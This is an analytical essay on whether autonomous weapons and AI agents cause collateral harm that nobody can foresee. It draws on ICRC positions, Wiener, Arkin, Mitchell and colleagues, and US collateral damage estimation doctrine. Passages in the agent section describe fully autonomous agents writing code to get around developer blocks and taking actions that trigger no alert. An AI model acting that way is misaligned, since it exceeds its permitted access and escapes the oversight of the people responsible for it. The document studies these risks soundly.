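# Unforeseen Collateral Harm from AI Systems with Authority to Act, Including Lethal Force

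## What it means to give a machine authority to act and to foresee its harm

Authority to act is permission for a system to carry out actions without a person approving each one. This authority can be harmless, as in a thermostat, or lethal, as in a landmine. People now give machines much broader authority. Armed forces field weapons that select and strike targets after launch, and companies let general-purpose AI models operate computers without step-by-step approval. Both can harm people whom no one meant to affect. People disagree about whether this is a new kind of harm and whether those who switch on the systems could have foreseen it.

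Weapons have drawn most of the diplomatic attention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its members agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons. The scope of such a ban would depend heavily on how "unpredictable" is defined.

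### From advice to action

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions while a person decides. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines imagery and other intelligence on a screen, marks possible targets and helps staff rank them, and an officer orders the strike. Strictly speaking, such software has no authority to act, but the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists it among the uses that worry the organisation, partly because people rely too much on its output. If an officer approves whatever ranks highest, the ranking in effect determines the decision.

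An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes how sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar echo. The system strikes when the readings match a target profile, which is a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature of a type of tank. This process does not require AI, and a mine meets the ICRC's definition even if its target profile is only a weight on a plate.

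The person who activates such a weapon still decides a lot about what it attacks. In its *Rolling Text* (2025), the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafted its own definition, which counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Sari argues in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) that operators always do part of the selecting, because they narrow the possible targets by operational and legal criteria before the system picks one. Operators leave the system to choose the particular target, such as a truck, and when and where to strike it.

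Many autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can stop them. The US Navy's Phalanx is a ship-mounted close-in defence gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar and shoots them down. The ICRC describes guns of this class as human-supervised because the operator can cancel or suspend an attack. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) instead classifies Phalanx as "out-of-the-loop", on the ground that no human can monitor and react at anything like the gun's speed. Both descriptions are accurate, because the operator can stop the gun but has very little time to do so when a missile is seconds away.

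Weapons that find and attack targets on their own are at the far end of the scale. A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives. The best-known example is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a quadcopter with a warhead and AI for finding and tracking targets, because fighters in Libya's civil war may have let it attack people autonomously. The evidence does not establish that they did, and *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban* (Dawes, 2021), which draws on a UN report about the war, also says only that it may have happened. An operator can also fly this kind of drone and choose the target by hand, so autonomy depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its design. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), accordingly treats autonomy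 as the degree of latitude a system has in how it reaches its goals.

How much damage that latitude does depends heavily on the setting. The ICRC reports that militaries now typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a supervisor. Mines are the exception, because armies laid them with far fewer restrictions. They harmed civilians, and most states eventually banned the anti-personnel kind. The ICRC worries that loitering munitions, swarms and AI-assisted targeting are now weakening the practices that kept the other systems away from civilians.

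An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model that is given a goal and tools and chooses its own steps towards the goal. An agent asked to repair a fault on a company network might read files, write and run code, log in to other machines and change their settings. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes a broad category of machine-based systems that, once activated, carry out processes in service of a human's goal without human input at the time. This category includes both AI agents and autonomous weapons. In both cases, a person sets the goal and the conditions beforehand and learns afterwards what specific actions the system took.

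These differences matter just as much for foresight. A munition can do roughly one harmful thing, and a fixed target profile governs when it does it, so its user has to predict only what it will hit. An agent has an open-ended set of actions and no equivalent of a target profile, so its user has to predict both what it will do and what it will affect. An agent usually causes harm through data and services, and engineers can sometimes undo that harm from a backup, which is impossible after a strike. But a network has no geographic boundary to contain the harm, and Lundgren and Wood point out that some cyber-attacks are hard to control once they have begun. The laws of war govern an agent only when someone uses it in an armed conflict.

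The line between the two categories is not always clear. Lundgren and Wood observe that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, read literally, would cover a propaganda chatbot, which "selects" users and "engages" them by posting messages. They take this as a sign that the definition is too broad, and it seems sensible to classify chatbots and armed drones separately. They also warn against reading too much into verbs like "choose" and "decide", because a machine executes a process, and any choice in the moral or legal sense remains with people.

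### Collateral harm and three rules of war

Collateral harm is harm to people or things that were not the object of the action. For an AI agent, that means harm to people whose files, money or services had no part in the task. In war, it means incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects. An autonomous weapon can cause it by striking the right target and killing a family next door, or by striking a civilian vehicle that matches its target profile. Lawyers tend to call only the first case "incidental" and treat the second as mistaken identity, which is the subject of much of the argument about machines.

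Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, carry most of the debate.

Under the principle of distinction, parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and attack only combatants and military objectives. A civilian lorry that soldiers have requisitioned is a lawful target only while they use it, so its status can change after a weapon is activated but before it strikes.

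Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The ICRC stresses that this judgement is made in advance and includes all direct and indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable at the time.

Precautions are the feasible steps that anyone planning or deciding on an attack must take to minimize civilian harm. They include warning civilians and verifying that the target is what the attacker believes it is.

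Each rule requires a person to judge something before the weapon strikes. An operator who picks the target can finish these checks before launch. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that when the system picks the target, the operator cannot finish them at activation, because no particular target has been selected yet.

### Three grades of ignorance

"Nobody could have known" can mean several things, and people on both sides of this debate switch between the meanings. One hypothetical weapon is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a loitering munition is programmed with the target profile of a military truck, and a commander wants to send it over a road that 50 civilian trucks will use while it circles.

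In the mildest case, the commander knows both the kind of failure and its rate. In trials on similar roads, the weapon sometimes mistook a civilian truck for a military one, with a false-positive rate (the share of non-targets it wrongly classes as targets) of 2 percent. If the errors are independent and the weapon does not engage a real target first, the chance that it will class at least one of 50 civilian trucks as a target is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The commander knows enough to call off the attack, even without knowing which truck the weapon would misclassify.

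Suppose the weapon is moved to another front, where refugees have covered their trucks with tarpaulins and the enemy has put out decoys. The commander still knows that it can confuse one truck with another, but nobody knows how often it will do so there, because the trials took place under other conditions. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift. By the same calculation as before, the chance of at least one false match is about 22 percent if the true rate is 0.5 percent, and above 99 percent if it is 10 percent.

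In the worst case, nobody has thought of the kind of failure that occurs, so examples can only come from hindsight. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from a well-known one. Researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and an image-recognition network labelled it an ostrich. Before results like that, a team testing our truck-hunting munition would have tried dust, darkness and bad weather, but would have had little reason to try invisible changes to the picture. Such tampering is now a standard item on a tester's list, although nobody knows how often it would happen in battle. Failures do move from unthought-of to known, but often only after somebody has run into them.

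UNIDIR calls the problem "known unknowns". According to the institute's summary of its 2021 report of that name, autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because the data they meet in war will differ from the data used to develop them. Such failures span the last two cases. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical fault that nobody could specifically have anticipated. But they add that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowing this is arguably enough to anticipate some sort of harm. Whether such general knowledge counts as foresight is one of the central questions in the debate.

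### Foreseen, foreseeable and predictable

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person with the information available could have anticipated it, whether or not anyone did. If farmers along a road drive the same model of truck as the enemy, and the commander never asked who else drove it, the resulting deaths were unforeseen but foreseeable. A kind of failure that never occurred to anyone may also have been foreseeable, if ordinary testing would have revealed it. The law of war also applies a standard of reasonable foresight, rather than relying on what the commander actually foresaw.

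Whether a failure is foreseeable also depends on what information a person has. A manufacturer may be able to foresee a failure that surprises an officer in the field who has never read the test results. Spazian and colleagues note that how well users can anticipate what a system will do depends partly on their own capacity to understand it.

Predictability is a separate idea, the degree to which people can state a system's behaviour and effects in advance in given circumstances. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR report on military AI, distinguishes technical predictability, which concerns whether a system performs as it did in testing or earlier use, from operational predictability, which concerns what it will do in a particular place against a particular enemy. The technical sense is close to what engineers have long called reliability, which *Predictability and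 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016) describes as the traditional yardstick for weapons.

A system can do well on the technical measure and badly on the operational one. A well-made mine goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it, but the soldier who buried it cannot know whether that will be a soldier or a child. The ICRC (2019) likewise found that the consequences of autonomous weapons in general are unpredictable for the user because the specific target, timing and location are uncertain. This is true even when nothing malfunctions. Enemies add to the uncertainty by using decoys and false signals to make a system behave differently than it did in testing.

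Unpredictability need not be part of the definition of an autonomous weapon. Some scholars define these weapons partly by their ability to change their internal states, and a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field would be very hard to predict. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition settles the argument in advance, because nobody could lawfully use a weapon that nobody can adequately test. I think they are right, so predictability should be measured case by case.

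### The claim and the three positions

The claim examined here is that AI systems with authority to act cause a different kind of collateral harm from the kind human judgement causes, and that the people who deploy these systems cannot foresee it. Arthur Holland Michel asserted both parts in UNIDIR's announcement of the "known unknowns" report. He said that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

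Either part of the claim can be true without the other. A machine's errors might be unlike any human's but still occur at a steady, measurable rate, which would make them distinct but foreseeable. Or they might be unforeseeable in the same way as a frightened nineteen-year-old's errors, and so not distinct. The second part, that the errors are unforeseeable, also has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that the commander cannot say in advance which truck will be hit by mistake, which is true of nearly every autonomous weapon and proves little. A more serious charge is that the commander cannot estimate the error rate, and the most serious is that no reasonable person would have looked for that kind of error.

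There are three competing positions. The first is that, at least for some failures, these systems go wrong in ways that have no human counterpart and that no feasible amount of testing would reveal beforehand. The second is that the harm is not different in kind, because people also misidentify targets for reasons nobody predicted, and because machines are not afraid and "don't forget their orders", as a Pentagon official quoted in *Warfare* said in 2005. The third is that users can limit the harm without foreseeing each failure, by restricting where, for how long and against what a system may act.

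## The case that these systems cause harm nobody can foresee

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that a machine might do harm its makers could not foresee. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article already contains much of the case that people now make against autonomous weapons and AI agents.

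### Wiener, Samuel and a game of draughts

Wiener took his main example from IBM's work on programs that played draughts. Such a program scored each possible move by weighing factors such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the rest could move. It also reviewed the record of earlier games and adjusted the weights to fit those that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could clearly beat its programmer. The programmer had supplied the list of factors, but the program learned the tactics and the final weights, and they could surprise him.

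Wiener granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that a machine far faster than its makers may finish its task, and do its damage, long before they understand how it is doing the task. An off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to press it. Wiener compared an operator who lacks that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stay on his feet because he cannot sense the position of his limbs.

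He applied this to weapons too. He thought learning machines might well come to control the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train them on real wars of that kind, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. The machines would have to learn from war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

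Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a well-known draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In the reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

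Samuel was right about where a program's behaviour comes from, but that does not show that anyone can predict it. He supplied the factors and the rule for adjusting their weights, and everything the program did followed from these and the games it played. Yet a programmer can lose to such a program, which would not happen if he could work out its moves in advance.

The reply works better as a point about blame. In draft comments on an earlier essay by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained that people who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings", and he thought events had shown their fears to be largely unjustified. That was reasonable in 1981, but Samuel also observed that people had used computers mainly to store and process information, so the evidence up to then came mostly from machines without authority to act.

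### The predictability problem

Wiener's worry is now called the "predictability problem". Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) phrase it as the question "what will an AI system do?" in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute in London. They are concerned with whether people deploying a system can foresee the result, not whether it follows logically from how the system works, so Samuel's objection does not apply.

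Taddeo and colleagues claim that a modern AI system goes through so many stages of design, development and deployment that nobody can account for every source of error. Their bolder claim is that even a system with no errors could produce results that are "formally correct (but unwanted)" and that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose a loitering munition set to target military trucks destroys one that is full of prisoners. The software classified the truck correctly, so a more accurate classifier would not have prevented the deaths.

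CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on defence policy, argues that making a system more capable usually helps if it is merely bad at its job, but a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things may only get better at hitting them. Wiener's war game illustrates the same problem, which is a reason to doubt that unforeseen harm will fade as the technology matures.

Still, an officer could have thought of prisoners in trucks, and it is hard to give an example of an unforeseeable result without foreseeing it. Taddeo and colleagues treat the problem as a risk to manage. They propose adapting a safety engineering principle that requires operators to make a risk as low as is reasonably practical, and tolerating less risk where more is at stake. That advice makes sense only if people can foresee the harm in general terms, even when they cannot say what form it will take.

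### What the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know

For weapons, the most detailed version comes from the ICRC, in the position paper that it published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person activates the weapon. After that, its surroundings set off each strike, whenever something matches its target profile.
2. A target profile describes a type of thing, not a particular one. So the user does not choose, and probably will not know, who or what will set off a strike, exactly when and where this will happen, or who else it will hurt.
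3. Circumstances change between activation and strike. A fighter may collapse from a wound, for instance. The user therefore has to think through every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and the whole time that it is active.
4. To do that, the user must know how the weapon will respond in each of those situations. If the system is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, the user may not know this. The ICRC likens the use of such a weapon to "blind firing".
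5. Some systems could go on learning after activation, and then they may apply force in ways that the user did not foresee. Swarms, in which many machines coordinate with each other, may also develop behaviour of their own.

The ICRC concludes that nobody can direct such an opaque or self-changing weapon, or limit its effects, as the law of war requires.

Steps 1 to 3 apply to every autonomous weapon, however simple, while steps 4 and 5 apply only to systems that are opaque, keep learning or swarm. The first three steps establish only the weakest version of the claim, that the user cannot identify the victim in advance.

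The ICRC gives surrender as an example. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands could look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder it and shoot. Even people disagree about some signals. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could cover every way people show that they are out of the fight. This is a good reason to expect mistakes, but the ICRC has described them in advance, so this kind of failure is foreseeable even though we don't know how often it would happen.

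The paper is more persuasive on surprises specific to war. An enemy can deceive or hack a weapon, and weapons on opposing sides can interact in ways that neither side planned. For these reasons, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Testing for these conditions is hard because an enemy looks for weaknesses that the tests missed.

The ICRC's treatment of probability is weaker. It says people can predict the behaviour of a complex swarm only as a probability distribution "tied to anticipated environmental inputs", and it finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. But commanders rely on probabilities all the time. An artillery officer knows how widely shells scatter around the aim point, but not where the next one will land. The real difficulty is that engineers work out the odds for the conditions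 they anticipate, and those odds are no guide to other conditions.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. However, it accepts that users can assess the harm from other autonomous weapons in advance if strict limits on their use keep the number of possible outcomes small.

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, want a similar treaty, and they usually describe their demand as "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Their case depends less on foresight, because they also hold that a machine that kills people on the basis of sensor data violates human dignity even if it never makes a mistake.

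### Why opacity and autonomy are worse together

Opaque software is common, and much of it does little damage because a person checks its output before anyone acts on it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of a security service that uses an opaque image-recognition system to flag threats. The system flags an unarmed man because of a quirk in its training that its users could not have predicted. Someone reviews the video, sees that he has no weapon, and leaves him alone. If the system could act without that review, the same error could get him hurt.

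If the same software controls a weapon that fires at whatever it identifies as a threat, no one reviews the video, and no one can call the weapon off when it is out of radio range.

Opacity also makes errors harder to prevent. Users who know that a system fails at dusk can forbid its use then, but they cannot set such a rule if they do not know what causes its mistakes. If the system is also autonomous, they lose the chance to catch an error as it happens.

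Opacity and autonomy multiply each other's risks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system would make 100 dangerous errors in a year of unrestricted use. Users who understand its weaknesses can avoid 90 percent of these by restricting where they use it, and a person who checks every output catches 90 percent of the rest. With both safeguards, one error gets through. With either safeguard alone, ten do. If the system is opaque and acts alone, neither safeguard applies and all 100 get through. Real figures would be messier, partly because people who do not know how a system fails may also be worse at spotting its failures.

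Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if, for example, its neural network has too many connections for anybody to trace, or engineers retrain it every few weeks, before reviewers have finished with the old version. More time and staff could reduce this kind of opacity. Opacity in principle is worse, because no user or developer is in a position to understand the system at all. For instance, if a system can rewrite its own program while it runs, nobody can say for certain afterwards which code was running. Wood and Rebera think that virtually every system trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways, at least in part. Software that follows hand-written rules is generally transparent, and small learned models can be, so the argument does not apply to everything that people call AI.

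An opaque system can also be predictable, though people often confuse opacity with unpredictability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they could predict its effects fairly well because they had given it to so many patients. An opaque classifier can behave just as consistently. But users who cannot see why it has worked so far have little reason to be confident that it will work in new conditions. Such conditions are more likely in war than in medicine, because an enemy has good reason to make each battle different from the last, while new patients usually resemble earlier ones.

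Wood and Rebera argue that armies can use opaque systems responsibly if the people using them have good character, trained judgement and some minimum knowledge of how the systems function. That is plausible for the man on the video, because the reviewer can look at the footage. But when a weapon will be out of radio range, the officer has to make every judgement before launch, with the least information.

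### The wider version for AI agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about general-purpose agents and supports it with a military near miss. In 1980, American warning computers, which had no authority to launch anything, showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

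Their thesis is that risk to people rises with each degree of control that a user hands over. They arrange AI systems on a scale of five levels:

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which preset path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What functions the program carries out |
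| Multi-step agent | What to do next, how, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What code to write and run | Nothing, unless an outside limit holds |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose building systems at the highest of their five levels. At the lower four, developers decide what code the system can access, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level can write and run new code, so it might get around such a block and could create security breaches "unforeseen by developers".

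People who make this case also expect harm from combinations of steps that are harmless on their own. An agent with permission to read a customer list, summarise documents and send email might send a stranger a summary that contains the list, even though no single permission was reckless. Agents can also work through the same screens and accounts as a human user, so a deleted file or an unwanted purchase may look like the user's own doing and trigger no alert.

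Mitchell and colleagues base their case on reasoning and did not count accidents at each level of autonomy. They collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, grouped them under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each value would fare as autonomy grows. They found that more autonomy brings risks but also benefits, such as systems that can give more help, and they favour agents that leave people some control.

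The scale also leaves out what the agent can access. An agent that writes any code it likes on a sealed test machine can do very little harm, while a much simpler system could empty a bank account if it can transfer money. Mitchell and colleagues also use the bank account as an example, but they treat it as a matter of flexibility and don't include it in the levels. Risk probably rises with each degree of control if the agent's permissions stay the same, but a company that lets an agent choose its own steps and withdraws its access to customers' data may well end up with less risk than before.

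Mitchell and colleagues also call the harms they fear "foreseeable". They argue that developers cannot predict which breaches an unrestricted agent will create but can predict that it will create some, and that this is reason enough not to build it. That claim is easier to defend than "nobody could have known", and it leaves the people who build and deploy agents with less of an excuse.

### Mines, missiles and the source of the surprise

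People have long used weapons without knowing what they would hit. Whoever buries a mine does not know what will set it off, and a pilot who fires a homing missile does not steer it all the way to its target.

The ICRC has an answer to both cases. Under its definition, a missile that locks on to a target a person has picked is not an autonomous weapon, even if it guides itself there, because that person knows what it is supposed to hit. If the missile goes astray, it has failed to do what the person intended, whereas an autonomous weapon can work exactly as designed and still hit something its user never had in mind.

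Mines fall under the definition, and the ICRC cites their history as evidence for its position. States tried restrictions on landmines in 1980 and tighter ones in 1996 before most of them turned to a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997.

This answer is consistent, but it weakens the case. If the user of a mine knows just as little about who will be hit, then AI is not the source of the ignorance, and the harm is not of a new kind. States were already writing rules for sea mines in 1907. The harm is also foreseeable, since anyone can predict what a mine on a footpath will do.

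The case depends on the systems' authority to act, their use of machine learning, and the presence of civilians. Removing the last two in turn makes it clearer what each contributes.

Most collateral harm disappears when no civilians are nearby, however strangely the weapon behaves. On the open ocean, a ship's gun with an opaque classifier might fire at a flock of birds, but the main danger would be to friendly ships and aircraft. The risk to civilians also depends on the type of target. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the signature of an enemy submarine, whereas a profile for utility trucks commandeered by soldiers could easily match the trucks of fleeing families.

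A weapon without machine learning may kill just as many civilians, but people can see in advance why it would. If its target profile is a written rule about heat, length and speed, an engineer can read the rule and list what else would match it, such as buses and farm lorries, although the user still does not know which of these vehicles will come down the road.

If a system has no authority to act, its errors may be just as odd, but someone has a chance to stop them, as did the person who reviewed the video of the unarmed man.

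The claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm is plausible because of machine learning. A trained network may respond to details of an image that no person would notice, as when one classified an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. If it does, nobody can list everything it will mistake for a truck. When the system is autonomous, such a mistake can lead to a strike, which causes collateral harm if civilians are on the road.

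The claim is most convincing for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because no one can test a version that does not exist yet. The ICRC raises this as a danger of machine learning, but the weapons it lists as already in use, such as mines, ships' close-in guns and certain loitering munitions, do not need to learn in the field to work. When a weapon's software stays fixed after training, its makers can at least test it in every condition they can think of.

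## The case that the risk is no different from that of human judgement

People who think autonomous weapons do no distinct kind of harm compare them with human judgement, not with a machine that never errs. An army without such a weapon would usually send soldiers or pilots, who also make mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if a weapon wrongly fired on one civilian truck in 50 and the soldiers it replaced fired on one in 20, using the weapon would save lives.

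On this view, it hardly matters that nobody can foresee each of the machine's errors, because the same is true of soldiers' errors. Commanders need to know only the two error rates, though in practice they rarely have good figures for either.

### Fear and anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives the best-known version of the argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He concedes that robots will never behave perfectly in battle but is convinced that they can behave better than soldiers.

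Arkin's main reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach under his coat may shoot first, because he could die if he waits to find out why. A robot could wait until the man pulls out a gun or a phone, and if it waits too long, the army loses a machine. Arkin adds that engineers can build robots that do not feel anger or panic, fit them with sensors that see through walls, and have them combine more information than a person could in the time available. Robots working alongside soldiers might also report abuses that the soldiers would keep quiet about.

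He also thinks machines can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of forcing new information to fit what one already believes. His example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's instruments showed the aircraft climbing.

Arkin's evidence of how soldiers behave comes mostly from a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were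 nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels.

These numbers are bad, and they support the claim about anger. But the survey covered attitudes and deliberate abuse, not how often troops killed civilians they mistook for fighters, which is the error a targeting machine is most likely to make. Arkin himself lists software that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to be solved.

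A robot can hold its fire because no soldier is inside it, but the same is true of a robot that a person steers from a distance. An operator in Nevada flying a drone over Afghanistan has no need to shoot first. Arkin acknowledges that remote control has not ended the abuse of drones, and he worries that distance makes killing easier. Still, the fair comparison for an autonomous drone is the same drone with the same sensors and a calm person deciding when it fires. It is much harder to show that the machine would do better than that person.

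Arkin has attached more conditions to his case over time. In *Counterpoint*, part of a published debate, he called the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" but recommended autonomous weapons only for limited uses, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020), he supported a moratorium until somebody shows that the weapons are safe and effective. He wrote that they should be banned if they cannot reduce collateral damage.

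### Lawyers and governments

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that critics were confusing an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of a weapon. Using a system that cannot tell fighters from civilians would be unlawful in a village but might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued that year that autonomy would arrive gradually through improvements to existing weapons, and that a ban would prevent any reduction in civilian deaths that autonomy might bring. All three preferred to apply the existing law of war to each system as it appeared.

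The US government took up the humanitarian argument in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. It lists five ways in which autonomy and related technologies could protect civilians:

- Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves once they no longer serve a military purpose.
- Software could search hours of drone video for civilians whom analysts would otherwise miss.
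- Better models could predict what a strike will do to its surroundings.
- Automated targeting could hit the intended object more accurately, with a smaller warhead.
- Robots could face enemy fire in place of troops, who then would not have to shoot back at once.

The second and third items directly counter the claim that AI makes harm harder to foresee. The United States argues that such software could show commanders incidental harm "that otherwise would not have been foreseeable". If an algorithm detects a family in a courtyard that a tired analyst overlooked, harm to that family becomes foreseeable because of AI. This is a good point about decision-support software, but an army could have that benefit without giving a machine permission to fire.

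The record behind the fourth item comes mainly from guided weapons. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge during the Vietnam War before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is strong evidence that guidance reduces the number of bombs an air force has to drop, but people had chosen the bridge as the target. The paper also cites missiles that lock on after launch, which it describes as looking for the target "that the human operator intends to hit". One of its examples, a bomb that scatters submunitions which find and attack armoured vehicles by themselves, is much closer to an autonomous weapon. The paper describes how this bomb is designed to work but gives no count of what it has hit.

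The American position changed little over the next two years. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the same group, repeated the five benefits and proposed that the group catalogue examples of them. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also described using a weapon to select and engage targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating it. The operator's ignorance of the targets is the ICRC's main concern, but American officials did not regard it as a reason for a ban.

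CNA (2018), an American research organisation that advises the military, recommended that diplomats focus less on the process of human control and more on the outcome, meaning how many unintended attacks occur. A person who approves every strike and often gets it wrong would do badly by this measure. However, nobody can apply the measure without knowing the outcomes.

Some objections to autonomous weapons would stand however few casualties the weapons caused, including the campaigners' appeal to human dignity and the claim that such weapons are evil in themselves. *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical paper that follows two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics, finds the case for the second objection weaker than some critics claim, but still strong enough to support a ban.

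### How American forces forecast civilian harm

The best-documented human baseline for this comparison is the US military's procedure for estimating collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes a version of it in detail. The procedure starts with a simple, cautious check and adds detail only if that check finds a concern.

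1. **The target.** Intelligence staff establish what the target is, from its appearance, its electronic signals or other evidence, and confirm this again shortly before the attack. The analysts who estimate the damage do not identify the target themselves. They check that somebody has, and stop if nobody has.
2. **The surroundings.** The analysts outline the target on an image and draw a second line around it, far enough out to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. They look inside that line for homes, hospitals, human shields and places such as chemical plants that could leak. If there is nothing of the kind and the target has no civilian use of its own, they rate the risk as low and the analysis ends.
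3. **The weapon's effects.** If they do find something, they redraw the line for a particular kind of weapon and then for a particular warhead and way of using it. A bomb that bursts underground throws fewer fragments, for instance, so it needs a smaller circle. For most of these checks, the edge of the circle is where a person standing in the open in a summer uniform would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.
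4. **The people.** If no permitted choice of weapon keeps the surrounding buildings outside the circle, the analysts estimate how many civilians the strike will kill or injure.
5. **Approval.** The commander compares that number with a cut-off set for the operation. Above the cut-off, the decision normally goes to a higher level of command. Below it, the commander must still judge whether the attack is proportionate.

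The estimate in the fourth step is a short calculation for each building:

*Casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)*

The number of people comes from a regional table of typical densities for each type of building by day and by night. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is to the blast, whether the people are indoors and how the bomb is fuzed.

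Suppose that a circle covers half of a two-storey house with 3,000 square feet of floor, so the affected area is 1,500 square feet. Nobody has counted the people inside, and the analysts rely on the table, which gives (to invent a figure) four people per 1,000 square feet at night. If only the outer half of the circle touches the house, the factor is 0.25, and the estimate is 1.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, which the analysts round up to two. If the inner half touches it as well, the factor is 1 and the estimate is six.

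The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts never to present a collateral damage estimate as a precise casualty count, and they describe the method as a mixture of probability, statistics and "operational art". They allow a rougher version for urgent strikes, which a soldier on the ground or an aircrew can do verbally, and they acknowledge that it increases the risk.

US joint doctrine dropped the casualty cut-off in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss before a campaign begins how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

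### What the forecasts leave out

The method assumes that the weapon works and that the pilot follows the plan. It omits secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target, because analysts cannot predict them consistently. It also does not count people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians or drivers on a nearby road. Analysts can therefore follow every step correctly and forecast no casualties, and the strike can still kill people on a passing bus.

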